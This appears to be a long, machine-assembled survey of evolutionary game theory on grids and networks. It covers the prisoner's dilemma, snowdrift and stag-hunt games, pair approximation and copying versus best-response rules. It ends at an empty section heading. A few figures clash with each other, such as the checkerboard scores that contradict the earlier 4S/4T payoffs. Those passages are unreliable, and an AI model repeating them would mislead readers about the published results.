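Hauert and Szabó apply the method to the game by considering two neighbours, one of which may copy the other. Each has three other neighbours, so there are 64 possible arrangements around the pair. For each arrangement, they calculate the two scores and the copying probability, count how a switch would change the number of each kind of pair, and weight the result by the arrangement's estimated frequency. Adding up the results gives two differential equations, whose steady state predicts the share of cooperators.

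The pair approximation correctly predicts that cooperators can survive above T = 1, but it greatly overestimates how high T can go before they die out. In Hauert and Szabó's game, the predicted extinction threshold is r = 0.290, almost 14 times the simulated value. For the weak prisoner's dilemma on the square lattice, the predicted threshold approaches T = 2 as noise vanishes, whereas the simulated threshold approaches T = 1.

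Part of the method's error comes from ignoring loops. On a square lattice, some of the six players around the pair are neighbours of each other, but the calculation treats them as unconnected. It therefore gives the same answer for a square lattice and a random regular graph with four neighbours per player. In simulations, cooperators do better on the random graph, and their share falls to zero linearly instead of following the directed percolation law.

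Takiguchi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Analytical Framework for the Approximate Master Equation*, identify another source of error in the pair approximation. They start from a more detailed method that groups players by their own strategy and the number of neighbours in each state. The pair approximation is a special case that treats those neighbours as independent of one another. In its steady state, among players with the same number of cooperating neighbours, switches from cooperation to defection must equal switches the other way. Real populations need not meet this condition, because a player's number of cooperating neighbours also changes when its neighbours switch. Imposing it biases the predicted steady state.

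Tracking larger blocks of players improves the predictions. For the square lattice, Szabó and colleagues found that blocks of 2 by 2 and 3 by 3 sites reproduce the peak at intermediate noise and the fall to T = 1 on either side. At K = 0.4, the 3 by 3 version predicts extinction at T = 1.0661, close to the simulated 1.0728. The 2 by 2 version wrongly predicts a sudden jump to full defection. On random graphs without triangles, Vukov and colleagues needed clusters of 11 players to reproduce the disappearance of cooperation at zero noise, since clusters of five and eight gave the wrong limit.

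No block of fixed size can reproduce the power law at extinction, because the fluctuations there extend beyond any such block. Exact formulas exist mainly for weak selection, which corresponds to very large K. Wang and colleagues explain that for general noise levels the calculation grows exponentially, so exact solutions are feasible only for special networks such as stars. The thresholds for grids at ordinary noise levels, including the one Villegas and Meloni published in 2026, still come from simulations.

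## The snowdrift game: why a grid can reduce cooperation

Cooperators die out in a well-mixed population playing the prisoner's dilemma, so a grid cannot leave them worse off. In the snowdrift game, cooperators and defectors coexist even without a grid, so spatial structure can either lower or raise the share of cooperators. For example, Villegas and Meloni found a threshold inside the snowdrift square below which cooperators disappear from a triangular lattice.

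Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli's 2004 *Nature* paper, "Spatial structure often inhibits the evolution of cooperation in the snowdrift game", contradicted a widespread belief, based mostly on the prisoner's dilemma, that having players interact only with their neighbours helps cooperation in general.

### The result of 2004

Hauert and Doebeli used the payoffs from the shared-shovelling story, in which T + S = 2, so T alone defines the game. It runs from 1, where shovelling takes no effort, to 2, where the effort of shovelling alone cancels the benefit of getting home. In a well-mixed population, the formula for the mixed equilibrium reduces to a cooperator share of 2 − T, which is 80% at T = 1.2 and 20% at T = 1.8.

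The EvoLudo tutorial that accompanies this work covers lattices where each player has three, four, six or eight neighbours. Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* uses proportional imitation, with one randomly chosen player revising at a time. Without a lattice, this rule leads to the well-mixed share of 2 − T, so any departure from that share comes from the lattice. In the tutorial's version of the rule, all the better-scoring neighbours compete for the site. Roca and colleagues tried both versions and found only small differences.

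On a four-neighbour grid of 100 by 100 players, the lattice raised cooperation only when T was close to 1. At most other values it lowered cooperation, and above T = 1.68 cooperators disappeared, although about 32% of a well-mixed population would still cooperate at that value. In an example near this threshold, about 20% of players on the grid cooperated, compared with 40% in a well-mixed population. For the drivers in the snowdrift, this means cooperation vanishes once the effort of shovelling alone exceeds about 81% of the value of getting home, even though a driver facing a defector would still gain by shovelling.

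In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) show similar curves for synchronous and asynchronous updating. They describe the finding as robust to changes in neighbourhood size and in the copying rule. The claim about neighbourhood size has held up better than the claim about the copying rule.

### How branches grow from one cooperator

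The payoffs on a four-neighbour grid show why cooperators spread but fail to form solid blocks. With T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, a lone cooperator among defectors scores 4 × 0.5 = 2, while each of its neighbours scores 1.5 for exploiting it. Under proportional imitation, players never copy a worse scorer, so the cooperator keeps cooperating and its neighbours may copy it. If all four do, the cooperators form a cross.

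| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator at the centre of the cross | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator on an arm | 1 | 2.5 |
| Defector in the corner between two arms | 2 | 3 |
| Defector beyond the tip of an arm | 1 | 1.5 |

The defector beyond the tip of an arm may copy the cooperator there, which lengthens the arm. The defector in a corner touches a cooperator in each of two arms and outscores both, so it keeps defecting, and either cooperator may copy it. The cross can therefore grow at its tips but cannot fill in its corners.

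At first, an arm is as likely to disappear as to lengthen. The defector beyond the tip copies the arm with probability 1/24 when it revises, and the arm copies one of its two corner defectors with the same probability. An arm that reaches a length of two is safer because its inner cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and scores 3, the same as the corner defectors, so it no longer copies them.

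New branches can sprout from the side of an arm, but they create gaps in which defectors do very well. A defector with three cooperating neighbours scores 4.5, and no cooperator can score more than 4, so the defector can convert any of those neighbours. On EvoLudo, a broad stripe of cooperators placed among defectors first expands and sends out branches. Once its edge becomes irregular, defectors cut into it until only a skeleton is left.

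The same counting gives three approximate thresholds for games with S = 2 − T:

- An arm outscores a corner defector when 1 + 3S is more than 2T, so the corners of a cross can fill in only when T is below 1.4.
- A lone cooperator outscores its neighbours when 4S is more than T, or T is below 1.6.
- Each member of a pair of cooperators outscores the defectors around it when 1 + 3S is more than T, or T is below 1.75.

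The simulated extinction threshold of 1.68 lies between the values for a lone cooperator and a pair. This agrees with Hauert's remark that the single-cooperator calculation gives too low a threshold, because larger patches survive longer.

### Compact clusters and thin clusters

Cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma cannot live in thin branches because each defecting neighbour lowers their score, whereas in the snowdrift game each one adds S. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010) compared the two games directly in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations* by placing a 5 by 5 block of cooperators in a field of defectors and letting it spread. They used an eight-neighbour grid, proportional imitation and asynchronous updating. Their prisoner's dilemma was the game of costly helping, with T + S = 1.

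| | Prisoner's dilemma (T + S = 1) | Snowdrift game (T + S = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators spread as one connected cluster | T below about 1.06 | T below about 1.35 |
| Clusters at higher T | Separate and compact | Separate and branching |
| Typical cluster near extinction | About 60 cooperators | One or two cooperators |
| Cooperators die out | T about 1.18 | T about 1.78 |

In both games, cooperators and nearby defectors quickly settled into a local balance. The cooperators' territory then expanded at a steady speed, so their number grew with the square of time until they reached the edge of the grid.

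The size of the starting block of cooperators mattered only in the prisoner's dilemma, where a small block usually failed near the extinction threshold and a 15 by 15 block often succeeded. In the snowdrift game, even a lone cooperator could survive below the threshold, but no block could survive above it. With eight neighbours, a lone cooperator scores 8S and each defector beside it scores T. The two scores are equal when T = 16/9, or about 1.78, which matches the simulated threshold.

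Fu and colleagues also measured the shape of the clusters. For each cluster, they counted the links between cooperators and the links from cooperators to defectors, and calculated

shape = (2 × internal links − external links)/(2 × internal links + external links)

The result lies between −1 and 1 and is positive if cooperators have more cooperating than defecting neighbours. On a four-neighbour grid, the cross of five has four internal and 12 external links, which gives (8 − 12)/(8 + 12) = −0.2. A 3 by 3 block has 12 of each, which gives 0.33. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations, the average stayed above 0.5, so cooperators had more than three times as many cooperating as defecting neighbours. In the snowdrift game, it fell below zero at about T = 1.32.

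Fu and colleagues suggest using these shapes to identify which game microbes are playing, since payoffs are hard to measure in real populations. Compact patches would indicate a prisoner's dilemma, and thin branches a snowdrift game. But compact patches are weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because cooperators also formed one large cluster in the group's snowdrift simulations when T was low.

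### Opposite results under other rules

In 1996, eight years before the *Nature* paper, Timothy Killingback and Doebeli reached the opposite conclusion about the hawk-dove version of the game. In this version, two animals compete for a resource, and each either escalates the fight (hawk) or backs down if the other escalates (dove). Hawks correspond to defectors and doves to cooperators. Killingback and Doebeli found fewer hawks, and therefore more cooperation, on a grid than in a well-mixed population.

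Roca and colleagues trace the disagreement to the copying rule. Killingback and Doebeli used copy-the-best, while Hauert and Doebeli used proportional imitation. When Roca and colleagues ran both rules on the same eight-neighbour grid, copy-the-best raised cooperation in the snowdrift game and proportional imitation lowered it.

A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows how the rule can make this difference. With eight neighbours, T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, each border cooperator scores 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 6.5 and each border defector scores 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Under copy-the-best with synchronous updating, all the border defectors switch together, so the cooperators gain a complete row and the border stays straight as it keeps advancing. On the line S = 2 − T, such borders advance when T is below 1.83, although defectors can spread from corners once T is above 1.6.

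Under proportional imitation, only some of the border defectors switch to cooperation at a time. If the defectors on both sides of another defector switch before it does, it has five cooperating neighbours and scores 7.5. The two new cooperators beside it score only 5.5 each, and two of the three original cooperators next to it score 7 each. All four may copy the defector, so the uneven advance of cooperation can let defection spread back into the cooperators' territory.

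Marko Sysi-Aho and colleagues found a third pattern in their 2005 paper *Spatial snowdrift game with myopic agents*. Their players use best response instead of copying, and a player that would gain by switching does so with probability p at its next turn. The value of p affected only how quickly the population settled.

With eight neighbours, about 70% of players cooperated at T = 1.2, compared with 80% in a well-mixed population. At T = 1.8, about 30% cooperated, compared with 20%. The grid reduced cooperation at low T and increased it at high T, the reverse of what Hauert and Doebeli had found. Cooperators survived at every T from 1 to 2.

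This reversal follows from the best-response rule. On the line S = 2 − T, a player does better by cooperating if less than a fraction 2 − T of its neighbours cooperate, and by defecting if more do. At T = 1.05 the fraction is 0.95, so a player with eight neighbours defects only if all eight cooperate. In a settled population, therefore, no two defectors are neighbours, and every cooperator has at least one defecting neighbour. Each defector has only eight neighbours, so at least one player in nine must defect, compared with one in 20 in a well-mixed population.

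At T = 1.95 the roles are reversed, and a player cooperates only if none of its neighbours do. Every defector therefore has at least one cooperating neighbour, so at least one player in nine cooperates. The well-mixed figure is again one in 20. Because a player can have only a whole number of cooperating neighbours, the share of cooperators falls in steps as T rises. The steps occur when T is a multiple of one eighth on this grid and one quarter on the four-neighbour grid.

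Even when strategies spread by reproduction or copying, a grid does not always reduce cooperation. *Spatial effects in social dilemmas* (Hauert, 2006) compares proportional imitation and two forms of the Moran process in a version of the game for groups of five, drawn from a player and its eight neighbours. In the birth-death form, a player chosen in proportion to its payoff replaces a random neighbour. In the death-birth form, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site, with chances proportional to their payoffs.

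Hauert illustrated the difference with three sets of payoffs for which a well-mixed population would have 50% cooperators. Under proportional imitation, the grid lowered the share to about a third in one case, left it almost unchanged in another and raised it in the third. Both forms of the Moran process raised it in all three. Across all the payoffs he tried, the grid's harmful effect on cooperation almost vanished under death-birth updating. His explanation is that the competitors for an empty site are usually not direct neighbours, so a cooperator has not been helping the defector it competes with.

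Hauert (2002) had earlier reported, in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, that a grid could increase either hawks or doves, depending on the payoffs and on how much chance entered the copying rule. Roca and colleagues criticised these short runs, but later work supports the general point. According to Roca and colleagues, Marco Tomassini and co-workers also found both gains and losses in cooperation in the hawk-dove game, depending mainly on T and the copying rule, and less on timing.

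The 2004 conclusion therefore holds when players compare themselves with a random neighbour and copy it with a probability proportional to its payoff lead. Fu and colleagues report that their own results also hold under the Fermi rule. But the 2004 conclusion reverses under copy-the-best and best response, so "robust" is too strong a word for it.

### How much the shape of clusters explains

Hauert and Doebeli attributed the loss of cooperation to the shape of the clusters. The best reply in the snowdrift game is to do the opposite of one's neighbour, so cooperators and defectors become finely mixed, with cooperators forming thin branches. These branches have long edges, where defectors can exploit more cooperators than they could around a compact block.

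In *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, a commentary published alongside the paper, Taylor and Day (2004) placed the change from rounded to finger-like clusters at the point where cost equals benefit (S = 0), which is the border between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game. They called the transition "perplexing".

Nowak and May found their large clusters of cooperators exactly on the border, at S = 0. An explanation based on the type of game would therefore need the players' behaviour to change abruptly as S rises above 0. Roca and colleagues object that no such change should occur, because neither the payoffs nor the equilibria change suddenly there. In their simulations, games on either side of the border gave similar results as long as the rule was the same.

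This is a good objection to a switch at S = 0, but thin branches do not require one. On a four-neighbour grid, the cooperator at the tip of a branch scores 1 + 3S, and the defector beyond it scores T. At T = 1.5, the branch can grow only if S is more than 1/6. Just inside the snowdrift square, branches therefore fail for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma, and they become viable gradually as S rises. The published pictures of the two kinds of cluster also come from games far apart on the payoff plane. In the shovelling game, cooperators die out well before T reaches 2, where the game's payoff line meets the border with the prisoner's dilemma.

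In snowdrift simulations by Fu and colleagues, the grid began to reduce cooperation at about T = 1.1, but the average cluster shape stayed positive until about T = 1.32. Between these values, cooperators had mostly cooperating neighbours and still did worse than in a well-mixed population. By this measure, thin clusters cannot be the whole explanation of the reduced cooperation.

Roca and colleagues give a more general explanation. Players on a grid respond to the share of cooperators in their own neighbourhood, not in the whole population. When cooperators cluster, the local share can reach the equilibrium value while the overall share is still below it, and in the snowdrift game this stops cooperation from spreading further. Roca and colleagues add that a forming cluster of cooperators raises the scores of the defectors around it more than those of its own members, so it breaks up.

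The first part of this argument must be about players near clusters, where most changes of strategy happen. It cannot apply to the average player, because every cooperator on a regular grid has the same number of neighbours, so the local share of cooperators, averaged over all players, always equals the overall share. The second part describes much the same process as Hauert and Doebeli did, since the defectors that break up a new cluster are those in its corners and gaps.

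The two accounts also seem to disagree about whether cooperators gather at all. Fu and colleagues describe the thin clusters as "negative assortment", meaning that cooperators meet defectors more often than they meet each other. But their measure is negative whenever fewer than half of cooperators' neighbours cooperate, whatever share of the population cooperates. If 40% of the population cooperates and 45% of cooperators' neighbours do, the measure is −0.1, even though cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

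Hauert also considers two observations of animals consistent with the spatial snowdrift game, which favours cooperation when its cost is low and hinders it when the cost is high. Meerkats commonly give alarm calls, which cost them little, while musk oxen often escalate their fights, where backing down could mean not reproducing. However, the well-mixed game also predicts more cooperation at low cost, so these examples are not evidence of an effect of space.

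### Checkerboards and divided roles

If the best reply is to do the opposite of your neighbours, the natural arrangement on a four-neighbour grid is a checkerboard, with cooperators on the white squares and defectors on the black. Each player then has four neighbours of the opposite type, so a cooperator scores 4S but would score 0 by defecting, and a defector scores 4T but would score 4 by cooperating. Under best response, no player would switch in any snowdrift game.

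The checkerboard also gives a higher average payoff than random mixing with the same share of cooperators. At T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, half the players cooperate in both cases. In a well-mixed population at equilibrium, everyone earns an average of 0.75 per game. On the checkerboard, cooperators earn 0.5 and defectors 1.5, for an average of 1, the same as if everyone cooperated. Each game there has exactly one cooperator, so the shovelling always gets done without being duplicated, but the cooperators do all of it.

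Copying destroys the checkerboard. Each cooperator scores 2 and has only defectors as neighbours, which score 6. Under copy-the-best with synchronous updating, every cooperator switches at once and the whole population defects permanently. Under proportional imitation, a cooperator switches with probability 2/3 each time it revises. Defectors score highly because their neighbours cooperate, so they lose that advantage when those neighbours copy them. The problem arises for all snowdrift payoffs because T is always larger than S.

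Best-response updating preserves a checkerboard, but a random start need not produce a perfect one. Two patches with opposite colourings can meet along a straight line. At T = 1.5, each player on that line has three neighbours with the opposite strategy and one with its own, and still has no reason to switch. If everyone in a field of defectors revises at once and always takes the best reply, the whole field switches to cooperation, then back to defection, and keeps alternating. Sysi-Aho and colleagues note that a small enough switching probability should damp such oscillations, and they avoided the problem by updating players one at a time.

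In a checkerboard pattern on an eight-neighbour grid, diagonal neighbours share a strategy, so each player has four cooperating and four defecting neighbours. On the line S = 2 − T, this pattern is stable only at T = 1.5, where players are indifferent between the two strategies. Alternating rows of cooperators and defectors are stable over a wider range, with T between 1.25 and 1.75. In this pattern, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours and each defector has six, so no player gains by switching within that range.

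Sysi-Aho and colleagues used several repeating patterns of this kind to work out the highest and lowest possible shares of cooperators. Their simulations stayed within those limits, but players settled into irregular arrangements instead of the repeating patterns. These arrangements differed from run to run, most of all near T = 1.5, where the largest number of different neighbourhoods satisfies the conditions. Neighbours can divide the roles without calculating a best reply, since checkerboards also appear when players copy emotional profiles instead of strategies. In Q-learning, players learn from their own payoffs instead of copying others.

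## The stag hunt: how cooperation spreads from clusters

In the stag hunt (T below 1, S below 0), the best reply is to match the partner, so full cooperation and full defection are both stable. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can survive without a grid, and unlike in the snowdrift game, there is no stable mixture of strategies for a grid to shift. The main question is which strategy takes over when both are present at the start. The starting share of cooperators determines this in a well-mixed population, while on a grid it depends largely on which way the borders between cooperating and defecting areas move.

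### Risk dominance

Full cooperation gives everyone 1 per game and full defection gives everyone 0, so economists call full cooperation "payoff-dominant". But a player who cooperates earns only S if its partner defects. A player who expects its partner to be equally likely to cooperate or defect would earn (1 + S)/2 on average by cooperating and T/2 by defecting. The strategy with the higher average is called "risk-dominant", which is cooperation when 1 + S exceeds T and defection when T exceeds 1 + S.

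Cooperation is risk-dominant exactly when the well-mixed tipping point, S/(S + T − 1), is below 50%. With T = 0.4 and S = −0.5, the tipping point is 45% and cooperation is risk-dominant. With T = 0.8 and the same S, it is 71% and defection is risk-dominant, even though everyone would be better off cooperating. For the two hunters with T = 0.5 and S = −0.5, it is exactly 50%, so neither strategy is risk-dominant.

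### A block and a border

Those borderline payoffs show clearly how the rule for changing strategy matters, because risk favours neither side. The table gives scores on a four-neighbour grid, along with what each player would score if it alone switched:

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Present score | Score after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Defector beside a lone cooperator | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
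| Cooperator in a 2 by 2 block | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Defector beside the block | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooperator on a straight border | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Defector on a straight border | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A player deciding whether to copy a neighbour compares their current scores. A lone cooperator scores −2 while its neighbours score 0.5, so it soon defects. In a 2 by 2 block, each cooperator scores 1 and the defectors beside it score 0.5. Under copy-the-best with synchronous updating, all eight of those defectors switch and the block keeps growing. On a straight border, cooperators score 2.5 and defectors score 0.5, so the border moves into the defectors' territory.

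Under best response, a player instead compares the scores it would get by cooperating and by defecting. The border defector's score would fall from 0.5 to −0.5 if it cooperated, and the border cooperator's would fall from 2.5 to 1.5 if it defected. Neither switches, so the border does not move. A defector that copies the border cooperator on its own does not gain that player's three cooperating neighbours. But when a whole row switches at once, the new cooperators support each other and score higher than they did as defectors.

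The advantage of copying extends well beyond this example. A border cooperator scores 3 + S and a border defector scores T, so the cooperator scores more throughout the stag-hunt square. Under copy-the-best, a 2 by 2 block of cooperators grows when 2 + 2S > T, which holds in three quarters of the square.

### Best response and the spread of conventions

Economists have studied the same problem in terms of conventions, such as which text-editing program colleagues use. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) surveys this work, much of which assumes that players use best response.

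In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) had players choose their best response but occasionally try the other strategy. In the simplest version, players on a circle each play their two neighbours. A defector next to a run of cooperators has one neighbour of each kind, so it earns 1 + S by cooperating and T by defecting, and it switches exactly when cooperation is risk-dominant. Two adjacent cooperators are then enough to convert the whole circle, while two adjacent defectors are enough to end cooperation if defection is risk-dominant.

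This changes how long a population can remain stuck in the other convention. Suppose 1,000 players all defect, with T = 0.4 and S = −0.5. If everyone plays everyone else, about 455 of them must try cooperating at nearly the same time before cooperation becomes the best reply. On the circle, two adjacent players are enough. Ellison therefore concluded that history largely determines the outcome in large populations with uniform matching, whereas evolutionary forces may determine it when players have few neighbours. Laboratory experiments found a similar pattern. In *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), neighbours around a circle eventually settled on the risk-dominant equilibrium, while fixed groups quickly reached the payoff-dominant one.

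On a two-dimensional grid, risk dominance is not always enough for cooperation to spread. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studied players who revise their strategies one at a time and make no errors. His "cut-off" is the share of a player's neighbours that must cooperate before cooperating becomes the best reply. It equals the tipping point in a well-mixed population, but each player applies it to its own neighbourhood.

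On a four-neighbour grid with a cut-off below 1/4, one cooperating neighbour is enough to make a player cooperate. Two adjacent cooperators therefore keep each other cooperating permanently, and cooperation spreads to the whole grid. A lone cooperator starts this spread with probability 4/5. It fails only if it revises before all four of its neighbours, since a neighbour that revises first will also cooperate.

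If the cut-off is between 1/4 and 1/2, a player needs at least two cooperating neighbours to cooperate. A defector facing the side of a rectangular block of cooperators has only one, so the block stops growing. Blume proved that the population then settles into rectangles of cooperators among defectors, unless one strategy fills the grid. These rectangles cannot be too close together, because a defector touching two of them would switch to cooperation and join them into a larger cluster. Whether cooperation spreads therefore depends on how densely the initial clusters are packed.

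In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) generalised the question to any infinite network in which no player has more than some fixed number of neighbours. He defined the contagion threshold as the highest cut-off at which a strategy can spread from a finite group to everyone, when each player gives the best reply to the previous round. The threshold is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a four-neighbour grid and 3/8 on an eight-neighbour grid. Widening the neighbourhood to the 24 nearest sites raises it to 5/12.

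The threshold never exceeds 1/2 on any network, so a strategy that is not risk-dominant cannot spread from a finite group by best response, except possibly in a tie. Morris explains resistance to contagion by cohesion, the share of neighbours that each member of a group has inside that group. On a four-neighbour grid, everyone behind a straight border has at least three quarters of their neighbours on their own side, so the border can hold for any cut-off between 1/4 and 3/4.

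Applying these limits to the stag-hunt square shows how often best response leaves a straight border in place:

| Grid | Best response: cooperators advance | Best response: border stands still | Best response: defectors advance | Copy-the-best: cooperators advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours | 1/6 of the square | 2/3 | 1/6 | Whole square |
| Eight neighbours | 3/10 of the square | 2/5 | 3/10 | 17/18 of the square |

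Local interaction can lead to coordination faster or slower than uniform matching, depending on where the population starts. Ellison's circle is fast because it escapes the wrong convention after only a few experiments. Blume measured the time to full coordination from starting patterns that already favoured the risk-dominant strategy. In a well-mixed population, each player then needs to revise only once, so the time grows with the logarithm of the population size. For a million players, it is about 14 times the average wait between one player's revisions. On a grid, the strategy spreads outwards from its first cluster at a roughly constant speed, so the time grows in proportion to the grid's width.

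### How far cooperation extends under copying

The last column of the table follows from a calculation by Roca and colleagues. With eight neighbours, a border cooperator scores 5 + 3S and a border defector scores 3T, so cooperators advance under copy-the-best when T − S is below 5/3. In their simulations, this was the main boundary between full cooperation and full defection. A well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors reaches full cooperation in only half the square. With six neighbours, the limit is T − S = 2, which touches the square only at a corner, so straight borders favour cooperators in every stag hunt inside the square.

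Copying can therefore spread cooperation even when defection is risk-dominant, which Morris showed to be impossible under best response. Players who copy success do not weigh the risk of switching alone. In one example from Roca and colleagues, T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, so a well-mixed population needs more than 65% cooperators to avoid full defection. On an eight-neighbour grid, cooperation took over from a starting share of one third under copy-the-best, and from one half under proportional imitation. Weidenholzer also reports models in which imitation leads neighbours to the payoff-dominant convention.

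Under copy-the-best, the boundary between full cooperation and full defection did not move whether cooperators started at one third, one half or two thirds of the population. Roca and colleagues explain that one suitable cluster is enough for cooperation to spread, such as a 2 by 3 block on an eight-neighbour grid. In the example with T = 0.65, the two cooperators in the middle of such a block score 3.05, while the best-placed defectors outside score 1.95. A 2 by 2 block fails because its members score only −0.25 each.

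This independence holds only with enough players and enough initial cooperators. A random arrangement on a 100 by 100 grid contains about 27 such blocks on average when one third of players cooperate, but only about 0.02 when one tenth do. With so few cooperators, the outcome could depend on whether a suitable cluster happens to form.

Under proportional imitation, the starting share still mattered, although the eight-neighbour grid increased cooperation at all three shares. Cooperators with few cooperating neighbours disappeared early, while denser groups survived and grew. On this grid, a player that joins a group of cooperators often neighbours more than one of them, which helps it score well. On the four-neighbour grid, adjacent players have no neighbours in common, and the effect was smaller, close to that of a random network.

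The starting share had a different effect under best response. Roca and colleagues found that, compared with a well-mixed population, grids helped cooperation when fewer than half the players cooperated at the start and hindered it by the same amount when more than half did. This symmetry is expected because a player using best response needs to know only whether the cooperating share of its neighbours is above the cut-off. Swapping the names of the two strategies therefore changes only the cut-off, from p to 1 − p. Copying lacks this symmetry because players inside a cooperating cluster score more than players inside a defecting one.

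### When defectors' borders move faster

When players copy one neighbour at a time, cooperation may not spread even if cooperators on a straight border earn more than the defectors facing them. Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, made all players on a four-neighbour grid alternate between two games. One was a harmony game with T = 0.9 and S = 0.1. In the main stag-hunt example, the other had T = 0.92 and S = −0.5. Cooperation spread during the harmony periods, but defection spread during the stag-hunt periods.

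With periods of 100 steps, a horizontal strip of cooperators narrowed over each full cycle because defectors gained more ground in their favourable season than cooperators regained in theirs. Szolnoki and Perc attribute this difference to cooperators needing coordination and smooth borders to advance, while defectors spread more aggressively.

An uneven border can help defectors in this stag hunt, as it can in the snowdrift game. On a straight border, a cooperator scores 2.5 and a defector 0.92. But if the defectors on either side of a border defector switch to cooperation before it does, it has three cooperating neighbours and scores 2.76. The cooperator facing it across the original border still scores 2.5 and may now copy it. At T = 0.5, the same defector would score 1.5, so an uneven border would help defectors less.

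Shorter seasons led to more cooperation. Each strategy spreads across the grid by moving its borders, which takes time, so a short season ends before defectors can make full use of their faster advance. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, neighbours divide into cooperators and defectors almost immediately, and longer seasons helped cooperation when the game alternated with the harmony game. The grid supported full cooperation over a larger part of the stag-hunt square than a random regular graph with the same number of neighbours. Random links prevent compact clusters and give defectors shortcuts into areas of cooperators.

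### When the starting layout does not matter

*Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, October 2026) compared a central block of cooperators with a random mixture, using the Fermi rule on a 100 by 100 four-neighbour grid. It reported that the starting arrangement changed how the population evolved but not its final state, which in the stag hunt was full cooperation.

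They made that comparison at only one set of stag-hunt payoffs, R = 3, S = 1, P = 2 and T = 1. These payoffs make cooperation risk-dominant, and rescaling them to R = 1 and P = 0 gives T = S = −1, which lies outside the usual square. More importantly, they apply only when everyone cooperates, because payoffs in the model change with the share of cooperators to represent an environment that defectors degrade.

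A cooperator who meets a defector earns 2, while two defectors who meet earn 1 each. When almost everyone defects, cooperators therefore do better than the defectors around them, so full defection is unstable. Without a grid, the same model settles at one third cooperators if it starts below one half, and at full cooperation if it starts above. It therefore lacks the defining feature of an ordinary stag hunt, in which full defection and full cooperation are both stable and compete.

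With fixed payoffs, the initial arrangement of cooperators can determine whether cooperation spreads. Suppose four cooperators are placed among defectors on a four-neighbour grid, with T = 0.5, S = −0.5 and copy-the-best updating. If they are scattered far apart, they all disappear, but if they start in a 2 by 2 block, cooperation takes over the grid.

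## How the network changes the outcome

Unlike players in a well-mixed population, players on a grid have only a few fixed partners, and those partners are often neighbours of each other. To separate these two effects, Roca and colleagues ran simulations on lattices and on random regular graphs with the same number of neighbours per player. They covered all four games, lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, and several rules for changing strategy.

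### Which games a lattice helps

Under proportional imitation, having a few fixed partners made little difference by itself. On random regular graphs, cooperation rose a little in the stag hunt, fell a little in the snowdrift game and hardly changed in the other two games. These effects faded as the number of neighbours grew from four to eight. The four-neighbour lattice gave nearly the same results as the random graph. The six- and eight-neighbour lattices raised cooperation strongly in the stag hunt and lowered it by a smaller amount in the snowdrift game.

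The table compares the eight-neighbour lattice with a well-mixed population when half the players cooperate at the start:

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | Almost no change | Less cooperation | Much more cooperation |
| Moran-type | Almost no change | Little change | Somewhat more cooperation |
| Copy-the-best | More cooperation over a wide area | More cooperation | Almost full cooperation |
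| Best response | No change | Little change | Little change |

A lattice therefore helps cooperation most reliably in the stag hunt. In the snowdrift game, its effect also depends on the payoffs. When T + S = 2, the eight-neighbour lattice raised cooperation for T up to about 1.7 under copy-the-best, but only up to about 1.15 under proportional imitation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, only the copy-the-best rule produced a large gain in cooperation. Cooperators advance along a straight border under the same conditions as in the stag hunt. With six neighbours, T − S must be below 2, which is true in half of the prisoner's dilemma square. With eight, it must be below 5/3, which is true in two ninths of the square.

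Roca and colleagues conclude that the benefit of space in the prisoner's dilemma "practically disappears" under other rules. This holds for the average over the whole square, which weights every combination of T and S equally, but cooperators do survive in the corner near T = 1 and S = 0. That corner contains every game in which the benefit of helping is much larger than its cost. If the benefit is ten times the cost, for example, T is 1.11 and S is −0.11. With proportional imitation on an eight-neighbour grid, Fu and colleagues found that cooperators survived up to a T of about 1.18 in such games. How much the corner matters depends on how common these payoffs are in real populations, which the average does not measure.

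### Triangles and shortcuts

The four-neighbour lattice behaves differently from the six- and eight-neighbour lattices because of its clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. On the eight-neighbour lattice, 12 of the 28 pairs are neighbours, so the coefficient is about 0.43. On the six-neighbour lattice it is 6/15, or 0.40. On the four-neighbour lattice it is 0, and on a large random regular graph with few neighbours per player it is close to 0.

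Only lattices with triangles gave clearly different results from random graphs. This was also true under copy-the-best, although under that rule the random graphs themselves raised cooperation in the stag hunt and, to some extent, in the prisoner's dilemma. The borders between outcomes on the payoff plane were in the same places for the four-neighbour lattice and the matching random graph.

Roca and colleagues used this result to settle an earlier disagreement. In 2001, Cohen, Riolo and Axelrod found that random networks supported as much cooperation as lattices, and concluded that players only needed to keep the same partners. Ifti and colleagues later concluded that clustering was essential. The 2001 study used four-neighbour lattices, which contain no triangles, so replacing them with random networks removed no clustering. Ifti and colleagues used eight-neighbour lattices, which do contain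 triangles.

Small-world networks combine high clustering with short paths between distant players. Roca and colleagues made them by rewiring each link of a lattice with a probability of 1%, while keeping everyone's number of neighbours the same. On an eight-neighbour grid of 10,000 players, this moves about 400 of the 40,000 links and leaves roughly 97% of the triangles intact. The final shares of cooperators were almost identical to those on the original lattice under all four copying rules tested, but the population settled faster because clusters could spread through the shortcuts.

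Clustering does not help on every network, however. The triangles must connect across the network, which they fail to do on the clique lattice.

### The dispute over Hauert's survey

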